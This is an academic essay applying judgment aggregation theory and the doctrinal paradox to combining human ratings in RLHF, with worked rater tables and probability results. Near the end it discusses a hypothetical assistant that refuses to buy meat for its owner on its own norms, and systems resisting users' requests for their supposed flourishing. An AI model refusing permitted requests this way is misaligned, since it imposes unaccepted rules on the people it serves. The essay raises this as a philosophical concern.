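# Judgment Aggregation and the Doctrinal Paradox Applied to Human Feedback on AI

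## How AI feedback is collected and what judgment aggregation studies

Judgment aggregation is the theory of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to logically connected questions into one set of answers. A court with several judges does this when it decides whether a contract existed, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. The obvious method, a majority vote on each question, can produce contradictory answers even when each member's own answers are consistent. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that every method meeting a few modest conditions has the same problem.

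Companies that build AI systems face a similar task. They pay people to assess what their systems write, those people disagree, and the companies have to combine the conflicting assessments into a single training signal. How useful judgment aggregation theory is to them depends on what they ask people and what they do with the answers.

### From a rating to a trained system

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That gives it fluency but little discrimination, and it will reproduce harmful or false text along with the useful kind. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks its simplest form into four steps:

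1. Raters, the people who assess outputs, rank or label several responses by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. If more than one rater assessed the same response, the developers combine the labels.
3. The developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score, to the labels.
4. They train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Each step involves choices that are easy to miss. The first is how to select and instruct the raters, and practice varies a good deal. Coyne reports that when OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in 2022, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its own researchers less than 75% of the time. That same year, an Anthropic team mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Because of such differences, two datasets that look identical can contain answers to different questions.

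Aggregation is explicit in the second step. Suppose two of three raters call a response accurate. The developers can record "yes", a hard label, or the share of raters who agreed, 0.67, a soft label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the hard label as the more common choice, sometimes after giving extra weight to raters with a better record. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), developers of many prominent deployments deliberately reduce comparisons to majority labels before they fit the reward model and treat the rest as noise.

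Disagreement among raters is not always noise. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected acceptability judgments in Malaysia on 107 prompts, with three raters per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority supported more than one response, so a procedure that keeps a single winner discards answers that most raters found acceptable. The study had only 20 participants, all from one country, so the figure is better read as an illustration than as an estimate for the industry.

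Often only one rater sees each item, so there is no explicit second step. The answers are instead combined in the third step, when software fits a single scoring function, the reward model, to answers from people who disagree. The data are usually records of the form "for this prompt, this response beat that one", and the software adjusts the reward model until winners tend to score above losers. The standard statistical tool, the Bradley–Terry model, converts a difference in scores into a probability of winning. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the method assumes one true reward function, which every rater reports with some error. If the raters want different things, fitting still produces a single function, and nobody has decided how it should weigh their preferences.

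The last step can amplify earlier errors. Training raises the score, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues work out, the trained model's probability of giving response *y* is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(β·r(*y*)), where r(*y*) is the score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, training raises its odds against the other by about 11% when β is 1 and about twentyfold when β is 30.

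Direct Preference Optimization is a variant that skips the third and fourth steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so the labels matter just as much. In another variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, gives that model written principles. The model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two responses marked A and B, and the developers record the probability of each answer.

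### Forms of feedback

The standard form of feedback is pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers often ask for a longer ranking and split it into pairs, so one ranking of four responses yields six comparisons.

Other pipelines ask for scores on separate attributes. Conitzer and colleagues mention work on training with several attributes at once, including helpfulness, humour and toxicity. A rater scoring accuracy might give 2 out of 5 to a biography with the wrong birth year. A rubric divides the assessment further, into a list of criteria that the rater checks one by one. For an answer about mixing two medicines, the criteria might be whether it names the known interaction, gives the correct dose limit, and tells the reader to ask a pharmacist.

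Policy-violation labels record whether a response breaks a stated rule. Coyne cites a 2022 DeepMind project, led by Amelia Glaese, in which raters checked responses against rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Finally, people can vote on the principles themselves without seeing any outputs. A participant might, for example, accept or reject "the system should admit when it is unsure". In Collective Constitutional AI, a group of outsiders chosen to be representative selects the principles, and a model then applies them. Bachmann and colleagues note that this process offers no formal guarantees and does not draw on established results about voting, although choosing a constitution is much like electing a committee, with values as the candidates.

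A pairwise comparison collects one answer from a person, while a rubric, a set of policy labels or a ballot of principles collects several yes-or-no answers, which may be consistent or inconsistent with each other. Judgment aggregation studies this second kind of feedback.

### Propositions, agendas and rules

Suppose a labelling guide contains three questions about a chatbot response: are all its factual claims correct, does it refrain from giving financial advice, and does it pass? Under the guide, a response passes if and only if the first two answers are yes.

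Each question corresponds to a proposition, a statement that can be true or false. The propositions here are *p* (the claims are correct), *q* (the response gives no financial advice) and *r* (the response passes), and ¬*p* means "not *p*". The agenda is the set of propositions the group must judge, together with their negations, which here is {*p*, ¬*p*, *q*, ¬*q*, *r*, ¬*r*}. A judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that one person accepts. It is complete if it includes an answer to every question and consistent if everything in it can be true together. Of the eight complete judgment sets on this agenda, four are consistent under the guide's rule: {*p*, *q*, *r*}, {*p*, ¬*q*, ¬*r*}, {¬*p*, *q*, ¬*r*} and {¬*p*, ¬*q*, ¬*r*}.

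List and Pettit hold that a person judges against *p* only by accepting ¬*p*, not by merely failing to assent to *p*. This matters for the design of labelling tools, because an unticked box may mean "no" or that the rater never reached the question.

A profile lists every rater's judgment set. If three raters can each choose among four consistent sets, there are 64 possible profiles. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns a collective judgment set to every possible profile, because the rule has to be fixed before anyone knows which one will occur. The table shows one profile and the results of applying three rules to it.

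| | *p*: claims correct | *q*: no financial advice | *r*: passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority voting | yes | yes | yes |
| Unanimity rule | yes | open | open |
| Dictatorship of rater 3 | yes | no | no |

Majority voting does well on this profile, though not on all 64. The unanimity rule accepts a proposition only if everybody does, so it leaves two questions open here. A dictatorship always copies the same person's judgments and is consistent if that person is, which is almost its only merit. List's introductory review *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009) also includes the inverse dictatorship, in which the group accepts the opposite of one person's judgments. Applied to rater 3, this rule yields {¬*p*, *q*, *r*}, which violates the guide because the response passes despite containing errors.

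The connection between the three questions here comes from the guide, while in the court case it comes from legal doctrine. It can also come from the propositions themselves, as in List's example of a government that must judge whether it can afford a deficit, whether affording one would mean it should spend more on health, and whether it should spend more on health. The source matters for AI feedback because if a guide asks about accuracy, advice and overall quality without tying the answers together, a rater can answer yes, yes and no without contradiction.

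### Rankings and degrees of belief

Two neighbouring problems are easy to confuse with this one, and List and Pettit open their paper by setting them aside.

Combining credences, or degrees of belief, is a different problem from judgment aggregation, which treats a judgment as on or off. Somebody can judge that rain is 70% likely, but that is a full judgment about a probability, not a partial judgment about rain. A soft label can look like a credence without being one. If two of three raters say that a response is accurate, the label of 0.67 describes the group, and every rater may have been certain. The probability that Constitutional AI records from its feedback model is closer to a credence, since it comes from a single source and reflects something like a leaning.

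The other problem is combining preference rankings, as when voters order candidates or friends choose a restaurant. List and Pettit distinguish the two problems by how the issues relate. Preference aggregation treats each issue as independent and looks for a collective ranking of the options within it, whereas judgment aggregation looks for a coherent set of answers to several interconnected issues. The boundary is not sharp, because "Response A is better than response B" is itself a sentence that one can accept or reject. List shows that the classic voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, is a special case of inconsistent majority judgments.

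### From courts to AI alignment

Judgment aggregation began with a puzzle about courts. In 1986 and again in 1993, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager observed that a panel of judges can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether it votes on the legal issues or directly on the outcome. Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox in 1992. An Italian author, Vacca, had published a similar example in 1921, but it had little influence. In 2001, Philip Pettit argued that any group that reasons from shared premises, such as a political party or a workplace, can end up with majority positions that contradict one another. He called this general problem the discursive dilemma. He and Christian List then modeled it formally and, in 2002, proved the first impossibility theorem. Others strengthened the result over the following decade, and Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe independently proved closely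 related theorems.

Computer scientists adopted the theory well before it was applied to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, taught it as a tool for software agents that must merge conflicting information. In one of her examples, a film recommender should suggest "The Lord of the Rings" only to users who are over thirteen, have watched at least two other fantasy films and have not said they dislike the books. The facts about each user come from sources that disagree. She acknowledged that natural examples outside the courtroom were hard to find, because people facing complicated collective decisions tend to talk until they agree. Raters who apply the same rubric separately cannot do that, so they are a better example than most.

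A position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, which grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, introduced alignment researchers to judgment aggregation. They argue that developers should use social choice theory, the general study of collective decisions, to choose whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. They worry, among other things, that feedback from diverse people will be inconsistent and lead to an inconsistent system. They give two examples of group irrationality, cyclical preferences and logically inconsistent conclusions, and mention the second only briefly, citing List and Pettit's 2002 paper. Their main proposals combine rankings or numerical ratings, for instance by having a jury rank each set of responses instead of the single rater used now. Their idea closest to judgment aggregation is an architecture in which raters justify their rankings by how well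 each response satisfies each principle on a fixed list.

Most later work has focused on preference aggregation. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes learning a reward function as a preference aggregation problem, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes RLHF as an implicit vote over pairwise comparisons. The survey by Halpern and colleagues cites 145 works, none of them devoted to judgment aggregation. One reason is that most of the methods it covers use only the share of the population that prefers one response to another, which leaves out logical links between questions. Bachmann and colleagues come closer to judgment aggregation by connecting labelling to epistemic voting, which assumes a truth that the votes can recover. But each of their voters chooses one label from a fixed list, which also leaves out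 the logical links.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) criticizes the preference reading on other grounds. It argues that the field has spent years refining how to combine preferences but has made almost no effort to check whether the responses it collects are preferences. Its concern is that the responses are unstable, because people put an answer together from the cues in front of them and may give a different one tomorrow. But a rater who reports that a date is wrong is not expressing a preference either, even if the answer is stable.

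## When a rating is a judgment and when it is a taste

A rater who marks a date as wrong is making a claim about the date, while a rater who finds a reply charming is reporting a reaction. Judgment aggregation deals with claims, but feedback data mixes them with reactions, sometimes in the same column. How far the theory applies depends on which answers are claims, and the wording of the question often leaves that unclear.

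### What changes when an answer can be mistaken

Philosophers call a statement truth-apt if it can be true or false. "This answer is accurate" is truth-apt, but simply liking the answer is not. The difference matters when raters disagree. Suppose a chatbot writes that Australia's parliament moved to Canberra in 1927. One rater accepts the claim and another rejects it, perhaps because she remembers 1913, the year the city was named. They cannot both be right. But if one of them enjoys the chatbot's jokes and the other doesn't, both may be reporting their reactions accurately.

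When raters judge a fact, even a unanimous group can also be wrong. If all the raters remember 1913, they are all wrong, and hiring more people with the same memory will not help. If they all enjoy the jokes, however, there is no further fact they could have missed.

A rater's judgments can also contradict each other. If she accepts that every claim in the reply is correct but rejects its claim about 1927, she has to give up one of those answers. A developer can spot the contradiction without knowing any Australian history. Expertise matters for judgments, so a historian's answer about 1927 deserves more weight than a passer-by's, but nobody knows better than the rater what she enjoys.

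The distinction between judgments and tastes is not sharp. "I enjoyed this" is true or false, since the rater may be lying or confused, but it is about her, so it cannot conflict with what another rater reports about himself. Tastes can also be incoherent. One rater's comparisons can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), just as majority preferences can, and *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends ruling out such patterns in advance. After each answer, the method it cites fills in every comparison that the answers so far imply, so the rater is never asked a question that could complete a cycle. An incoherent set of answers therefore does not show that the rater was making judgments, and a better test is whether a perfectly coherent rater could still be wrong.

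*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a preference can be a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered, so calling a rating a preference does not settle whether it is a judgment or a taste. The economist Philippe Mongin, in lecture slides on judgment aggregation, treats preferences as a kind of judgment. In his example, someone who prefers a positive inflation rate to a zero rate in the euro zone judges it to be preferable, usually because of other judgments, such as that zero inflation leads people to postpone their purchases. A rater who prefers one reply because the other gets a date wrong is likewise relying on a claim that is true or false, but the data will record only which reply the rater chose.

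### Five questions a developer might ask

The easiest way to sort ratings is to ask what would make an answer correct.

| Question | What would make an answer correct | If two raters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "Which do you prefer?" | The rater's own liking | Neither has made a mistake |
| "Is this claim true?" | The facts that the claim is about | One of them is wrong |
| "Would most people find this offensive?" | The attitudes of the population in question | One of them has misjudged the population |
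| "Does this break the policy?" | The content of the reply and the meaning of the policy | One has misread something, or the policy is vague |
| "Should an AI say this?" | Disputed: a moral fact, an agreed standard, or nothing beyond the decision itself | Disputed |

Whether most people would find a joke offensive is a matter of judgment, but it is easy to confuse with whether the joke offends the rater, which is a matter of taste. Suppose 60% of a community would find a joke offensive. If developers ask a representative hundred people whether it offends them, about 60 will say yes, and the soft label will be about 0.6. If they ask the same hundred whether most people would find it offensive, and the hundred know their community well, nearly all will say yes, including people who laughed at the joke, and the label will be close to 1. Both labels are accurate, but the first measures the share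 of people the joke offends and the second measures agreement that it offends a majority.

The policy question has a factual part and an interpretive part. A rater can tell whether a reply names a particular share by reading it. But whether a general explanation of index funds counts as financial advice depends on what the rule means, and if the wording leaves that open, the rater can only guess what the people who wrote it would say.

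"Should an AI say this?" is a different question, because a rater may think a statement is true and still answer no. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should answer.

Raters usually aren't shown these distinctions. Coyne notes that an instruction like "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" can be read in several ways. One rater may therefore give her own view, another the public's and another the company's. Some may answer without having a settled view.

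### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne sorts ratings by the role they play for developers. He asks why a developer who disagrees with a rater should take the rater's answer into account, and distinguishes three replies, which he calls models of annotation.

On the extension model, raters stand in for the system's designers, who lack the time to assess every output, and a rater's answer is useful only as a prediction of what the designers would have said. The designers should choose raters who reproduce their judgments and drop those who diverge too much. They should ask questions such as "Which best fits company policy?" and check the answers against gold-standard labels they write themselves. A majority vote is usually good enough for combining answers, because there is a single target and disagreement is mostly noise around it. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, with its 75% agreement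 threshold, fits this model well. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

On the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, so it would be irrational to ignore them. Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks. For facts, the designers should look for raters with expertise and ask something like "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" They can check the answers by measuring how often raters agree, on the theory that people converge on a real standard, though they can also converge on a shared mistake, as with 1913. A majority label is defensible here if the raters are individually reliable.

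To learn what a community thinks, developers need a representative pool of raters or people who are unusually good at reading the community. Coyne advises against checking these ratings by agreement, since a divided community should produce divided answers, and he recommends soft labels because developers want to estimate the division. But the question he suggests, "Would the community find this offensive?", doesn't measure how large the majority is. As the joke example shows, the share of people who say yes measures how confident the pool is about the majority. To estimate the majority's size, developers should ask each member of a representative pool about their own reaction.

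On the authority model, an answer counts because of who gave it. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give developers a reason to act without first giving them a reason to believe anything. A single rater lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a randomly chosen, representative group might have it if the company consents, much as a government can set up an agency and then let it make its own decisions. The questions should make the decision explicit, for example "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" Developers shouldn't check the answers against gold-standard labels or for agreement among raters, because the raters are setting a standard, not trying to match one. They can check little else beyond whether the selection was fair and the raters understood the question.

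They also can't use accuracy to decide how to combine the answers. Majority rule is the usual starting point, since many people accept that it can bind the losing side, especially if that side wins on other issues. Coyne also puts jury learning in this group, a 2022 method in which a developer chooses which people decide whether a comment counts as toxic, and in what proportions.

Only some of these models can be combined. A company cannot give a public panel authority over its system and also remove the panellists who disagree with the company. Evidence and authority are compatible, and Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts bind people both because juries tend to get things right and because their members are chosen at random. Extension can also include evidence if the designers want raters to follow the facts, in which case they should hire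 for expertise rather than resemblance to themselves.

Real projects often mix up the models. The InstructGPT instructions told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose idea of harm to use. Coyne suspects that instructions like these partly explain why raters so often disagree, which is plausible but untested. He is more worried about companies that advertise that they rely on the public's judgment while reserving the right to override it, because this appears to shift some of the responsibility for bad outputs to the raters.

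Coyne proposes splitting the assessment into separate qualities and collecting feedback on each in the way that suits it. He would use factual evidence for medication doses and evidence about the community for offensive song lyrics. He would leave tone mostly to the designers, who have a legitimate interest in how their product talks, and give political controversies to a panel with authority. This costs more and leaves open how much each quality should count in the final score. Coyne says developers already answer that question implicitly whenever they train on a single score.

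Assigning the questions to different groups also changes the aggregation problem. If historians assess accuracy, a public panel assesses offensiveness and staff decide whether the response passes, nobody answers all the linked questions, so nobody can contradict themselves. Any contradiction first appears when the developers combine the answers.

### The case against preferences as the target

Most alignment research has not drawn these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers, found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this outlook preferentist and argue that preferences are useful as information about what people value but should not be what AI systems aim to satisfy.

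Part of their argument is that a preference orders two options without giving a reason for the order. People construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the order has little information to guide it in a new case. A reward model also gives every response a single score, which assumes that people can always weigh their values against each other, but sometimes they can't. The authors give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. Neither may be better, and the two may not be equal either. They accept that a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where it is often clear how to weigh quality against cost, or correctness against verbosity.

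Preferences also change as people adapt to what is available, learn, and sometimes deliberately acquire new tastes, so it is unclear which version of a person a system should serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interaction with a system helps form the preferences that the system then satisfies. If the only test is whether people get what they want, a system that respects them and one that has taught them what to want will both pass.

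Most ratings are judgments, not statements of what the raters prefer. Raters answer questions like how well a response follows its instructions, or whether it is harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the answers goodness-of-a-kind judgments. A rater can judge that a reply is a good answer to a request for a cover letter without wanting a cover letter. On this view, developers who use RLHF misdescribe their method when they talk about satisfying preferences, because they are training systems to meet standards such as helpfulness, with the ratings as imperfect evidence of what those standards require. This seems right for most rating tasks, and it is easy to check by reading the raters' instructions. It does not hold for a tool that asks ordinary users which of two replies they like more.

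The authors then turn to combining preferences across people. The classic argument for adding them up comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Assume that every person, and the AI system, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and that all share the same beliefs. Assume also that whenever everybody prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y*, so does the system. It follows that the system's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

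U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where each weight is fixed whatever the outcome. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who did not know which person they would turn out to be should give every possibility the same chance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the theorem's assumptions and also argue that it concerns the wrong data, since it applies most naturally to people's preferences about their own welfare. If most users say they would enjoy a system that could write copyrighted short stories, their answers are a fair estimate of enjoyment but a poor basis for deciding whether the system should write them. They suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. If most raters do not notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system trained on the majority's harmfulness labels will fail to detect it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing aggregated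 preferences with standards suited to each system's role and negotiated by the people it affects.

The strongest reply on behalf of preferences is about who sets those standards. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because doing so would violate its norms. Its owner is then subject to a rule she never accepted. They argue that if this is coercion, the people who defined the norms are responsible, though whether it is coercion depends on background conditions. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about systems that resist users' requests in the name of the users' long-term flourishing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that their assistant would respect the user's autonomy and that its standards come from agreement. But where people haven't agreed, Zhi-Xuan and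 colleagues would fall back on norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and somebody, in practice likely the developer, has to decide which norms those are.

This reply is convincing about users but much less so about raters. A user who likes short answers has a claim to them, but a rater with the same taste has no such claim when she is assessing answers meant for somebody else. If she was supposed to judge whether an answer was complete, her taste is a source of error.

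Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends preference-based methods differently. Political philosophers disagree about whether one needs a full account of a just society before trying to improve an existing one. Pattison argues that RLHF is evidence that one doesn't, since developers collect local comparisons of better and worse, reduce obvious harms, and revise, without an ideal to aim at. The 2026 version concludes that preference-based alignment has a robust normative foundation. If so, this answers the complaint that these methods lack fixed principles. But Pattison's argument also depends on ratings being judgments rather than likings, because a comparison helps to reduce harm only if the rater is right about which reply is more harmful.

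In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) go further than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and argue for a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no vote can lower. Above it, they would let systems vary in language, register and conventions, and in how they trade off values, as long as they respect the floor. They acknowledge the objection that the floor itself comes from a particular culture. Someone who raises that objection could still accept the rough division, which treats ratings of accuracy as judgments and ratings of register as tastes.

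### Whether the judgment reading needs moral truth

Ratings of accuracy are the easy case, but many ratings concern harm, fairness or what an AI should say. If these are judgments, and judgments are true or false, then judgment aggregation seems to presuppose moral facts, which many philosophers deny. Slavkovik encourages this worry by defining the field as the aggregation of judgments about "the truth-value of logically related propositions". Non-cognitivists hold that a sentence like "slavery is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as condemnation, and not a belief. *The Very Idea of Ethical Arguments* (2014) quotes the philosopher Michael Smith, who replies that moral argument "only makes sense on the assumption that moral judgments are truth-assessable". If Smith is right, a non-cognitivist seems to have no grounds for treating moral propositions as logically related.

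The impossibility theorems need much less than this. List and Pettit start from the propositions a person accepts, and they require that set to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. Their consistency condition means only that the person never accepts both a proposition and its negation. Deductive closure means that the person also accepts any other proposition on the agenda that follows from those already accepted.

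None of the conditions requires any accepted proposition to be true. Mongin's handbook chapter *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) likewise describes the problem as explaining when and why consistent individual sets of accepted propositions lead to inconsistent collective sets.

Moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, makes no difference to whether aggregation produces a contradiction. If a panel of realists and a panel of non-cognitivists give exactly the same answers to the same questions, an aggregation rule returns the same result for both, because it is a function of the answers. If the result is contradictory for the realists, it is contradictory for the non-cognitivists too. A theorem that no function of a certain kind exists therefore cannot depend on what the panellists think about the nature of ethics.

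Moral propositions can be consistent or inconsistent with each other whether or not they describe anything. Logicians usually explain consistency by asking whether all the propositions could be true together, but that is a question about how sentences fit together. One of List and Pettit's own examples concerns plans more than facts. A political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence, and in September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. The pledges don't describe anything that already exists, but they constrain each other if the party won't borrow. The party needs a coherent position because it has to act on it and answer to its members and to outsiders. An AI developer needs one for the same reason, since its system has to either give the reply or decline.

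The theorems require a shared proposition that people can accept or reject, which excludes mere tastes. Raters who say "I enjoyed this reply" are each reporting their own experience, so there is no single proposition for the group to accept. "The system should use this tone" is a single proposition, and people can vote on it even if their votes reflect only taste. The theorems also require people to respect the logical links between propositions. A rater who accepts that a reply demeans a group, and that replies that demean a group are unacceptable, must accept that this reply is unacceptable. Non-cognitivists have trouble explaining why attitudes should combine in this way, but raters reason like this whatever their philosophical views, which is enough for the theorems to apply.

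Completeness is a bigger problem in practice. Someone who thinks that candour and kindness cannot be weighed against each other may be unwilling to judge a blunt reply either acceptable or unacceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this gap in people's preferences, and it can occur whether or not there are moral facts.

A developer can claim that a majority of raters is more likely to be right than one rater only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on their votes. On the extension model, that answer can be the designers' own verdict. On the evidence model, it can be the year that parliament moved or the actual reactions of a community, so it need not be a moral fact. When a panel has authority over whether a chatbot discusses a disputed election, there may be no such answer, and next year's panel could decide the other way without either panel having made a mistake.

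Developers do not always notice which argument they are relying on. Coyne quotes the Anthropic team that in 2022 let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The team hoped that data diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking. Averaging a crowd's answers helps when its members make different mistakes about the same question, because the mistakes cancel out. Two raters who mean different things by "harmless" are answering different questions, so averaging their answers does not produce a better answer to either.

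## How majority ratings contradict each other, and how often

Majority votes can contradict each other even if every rater understands each question the same way and never contradicts herself. The standard example, which List and Pettit take from Kornhauser and Sager, is a court of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour breached it. Judge A thinks the contract was valid but sees no breach. Judge B thinks the contract was never valid, but that the behaviour would have breached it. Judge C thinks the contract was valid and the defendant breached it, so only Judge C finds him liable.

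If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the two issues and apply the law to the results, he loses, because A and C form a majority for a valid contract while B and C form a majority for a breach. This clash is the doctrinal paradox. Liu and Xia (2021) point out in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* that the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson described a similar puzzle in 1837.

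The same thing can happen when raters judge a chatbot response. Suppose a labelling guide calls a response acceptable if and only if it is accurate and safe, and three raters assess an answer to a parent asking about a child's fever. Rater 1 finds nothing wrong with it. Rater 2 accepts the facts but thinks it is unsafe to tell the parent to wait until morning before calling a doctor. Rater 3 thinks the advice to wait is fine but the temperature given for a fever is wrong.

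| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A developer who stores the majority answers has a response marked accurate, safe and unacceptable. The guide rules out that combination, and no rater gave it.

This happens because the majorities consist of different people. Raters 1 and 2 find the response accurate, and raters 1 and 3 find it safe. Only rater 1 belongs to both majorities, so only rater 1 calls the response acceptable. Two majorities in the same group always share at least one member, but the shared members can be a minority.

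Whether the contradiction arises also depends on how the guide's rule is worded. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, defines a paradox as a case in which every individual respects some constraint but the group's result violates it. The constraint in his three-person example is only that if the first two propositions hold, so does the third, which is the half of the guide's rule that the majority breaks. Suppose the guide instead required a response to be accurate and safe to pass, but didn't require raters to pass every such response. Then "accurate, safe, not acceptable" would be a permissible result, since a response might fail for some other reason. Majority voting could never violate this weaker guide, because anyone who passes a response must also call it accurate and safe, so a majority for passing it is also a majority for each criterion. But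 the weaker guide doesn't specify when raters should pass a response.

### The general form

Pettit calls the same difficulty outside the courts the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit illustrate it with a company owned by its employees, who have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree to support the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable, and to oppose it otherwise.

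| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every employee opposes the sacrifice, yet a majority supports each of the premises for it. With three premises, the majorities need not have a member in common. Each employee rejects one premise, and the other two employees outvote them on it.

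When raters use a rubric to judge AI responses, the case to worry about is a response that passes every criterion by majority vote but fails overall. Suppose a response must meet all ten criteria in a rubric, and two of three raters each find one fault, on different criteria. Then 28 of the 30 answers are yes and every criterion passes by at least two votes to one, but the response fails by two votes to one. If the third rater finds a fault on yet another criterion, every criterion still passes by majority vote, even though all three raters would reject the response.

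List and Pettit call the general problem a dilemma because a group can either settle every question by majority vote and risk contradicting itself, or guarantee consistency and sometimes overrule a majority on the conclusion or on one of the reasons. How much this matters in practice depends on how often majority votes contradict each other.

### The chance of a contradiction

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated the probability of contradiction in a simple model with two premises and a conclusion that holds if and only if both premises do. Everybody accepts this rule, so each person has one of four consistent judgment sets: accept both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither. Each set has a fixed probability that is the same for everyone, and people judge independently. The majority judgments contradict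 each other if and only if a majority accepts each premise but fewer than half of the group accept both.

With three raters, this happens only when one accepts both criteria, another accepts only accuracy, and the third accepts only safety. Three people can fill these roles in six ways, so if *a*, *b* and *c* are the probabilities that a rater holds each of these judgment sets, the probability of a contradiction is 6 × *a* × *b* × *c*. When all four possible sets are equally likely, each has probability ¼, and 6 of the 64 possible profiles are paradoxical. That is 9.4%, which matches List's figure of 0.0938. The chance is highest, at 22%, when a third of raters hold each of the three sets and nobody rejects both criteria.

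In larger groups with equally likely sets, the chance of a contradiction rises to 21.6% for 11 people and approaches 25% as the group grows. Each rater has an even chance of accepting each criterion, independently of the other, so accuracy and safety each win a majority half the time, and both win a quarter of the time. Only about a quarter of the raters accept both criteria, so a large group almost never has a majority for "acceptable" and almost always contradicts itself when both criteria win.

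Assuming that raters toss coins is convenient but unrealistic, and List found that tiny departures from this assumption make a large difference in big groups. If 26% of people accept both premises, 25% accept only the first, 25% only the second and 24% neither, the chance of a contradiction is 9.75% for three people, 34% for 101 and 61% for 1,501, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. If support for one of the premises is 49% instead, the chance eventually falls towards zero. Small differences also matter when support for the premises is high. If 20% of people accept only the first premise and 20% only the second, a group of 1,501 contradicts itself 78% of the time when 49% accept both, and 22% of the time when 51% do.

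It is more natural to describe raters by how often they say yes. Suppose each rater accepts each criterion with probability *p*, independently of her other answers. She then accepts both accuracy and safety with probability *p*². In a very large group, the majority ratings will almost certainly contradict each other if *p* is between 50% and about 71%, the point at which *p*² reaches 50%. If 65% of raters call a response accurate and 65% call it safe, only about 42% will call it acceptable. With ten required criteria, the probability of accepting all of them is *p*¹⁰, and the upper limit rises to about 93%.

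List proved these limits, though he expressed them in terms of competence, the probability that a person judges a premise correctly. When all the premises are true and people judge them independently, a large group will almost surely contradict itself if competence is between ½ and the *k*th root of ½, where *k* is the number of premises.

There is also an exact formula for groups of any odd size. Write M(*x*) for the probability that a majority of the group says yes when each member does so with probability *x*. The probability of a contradiction is then

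M(*p*)ᵏ − M(*p*ᵏ)

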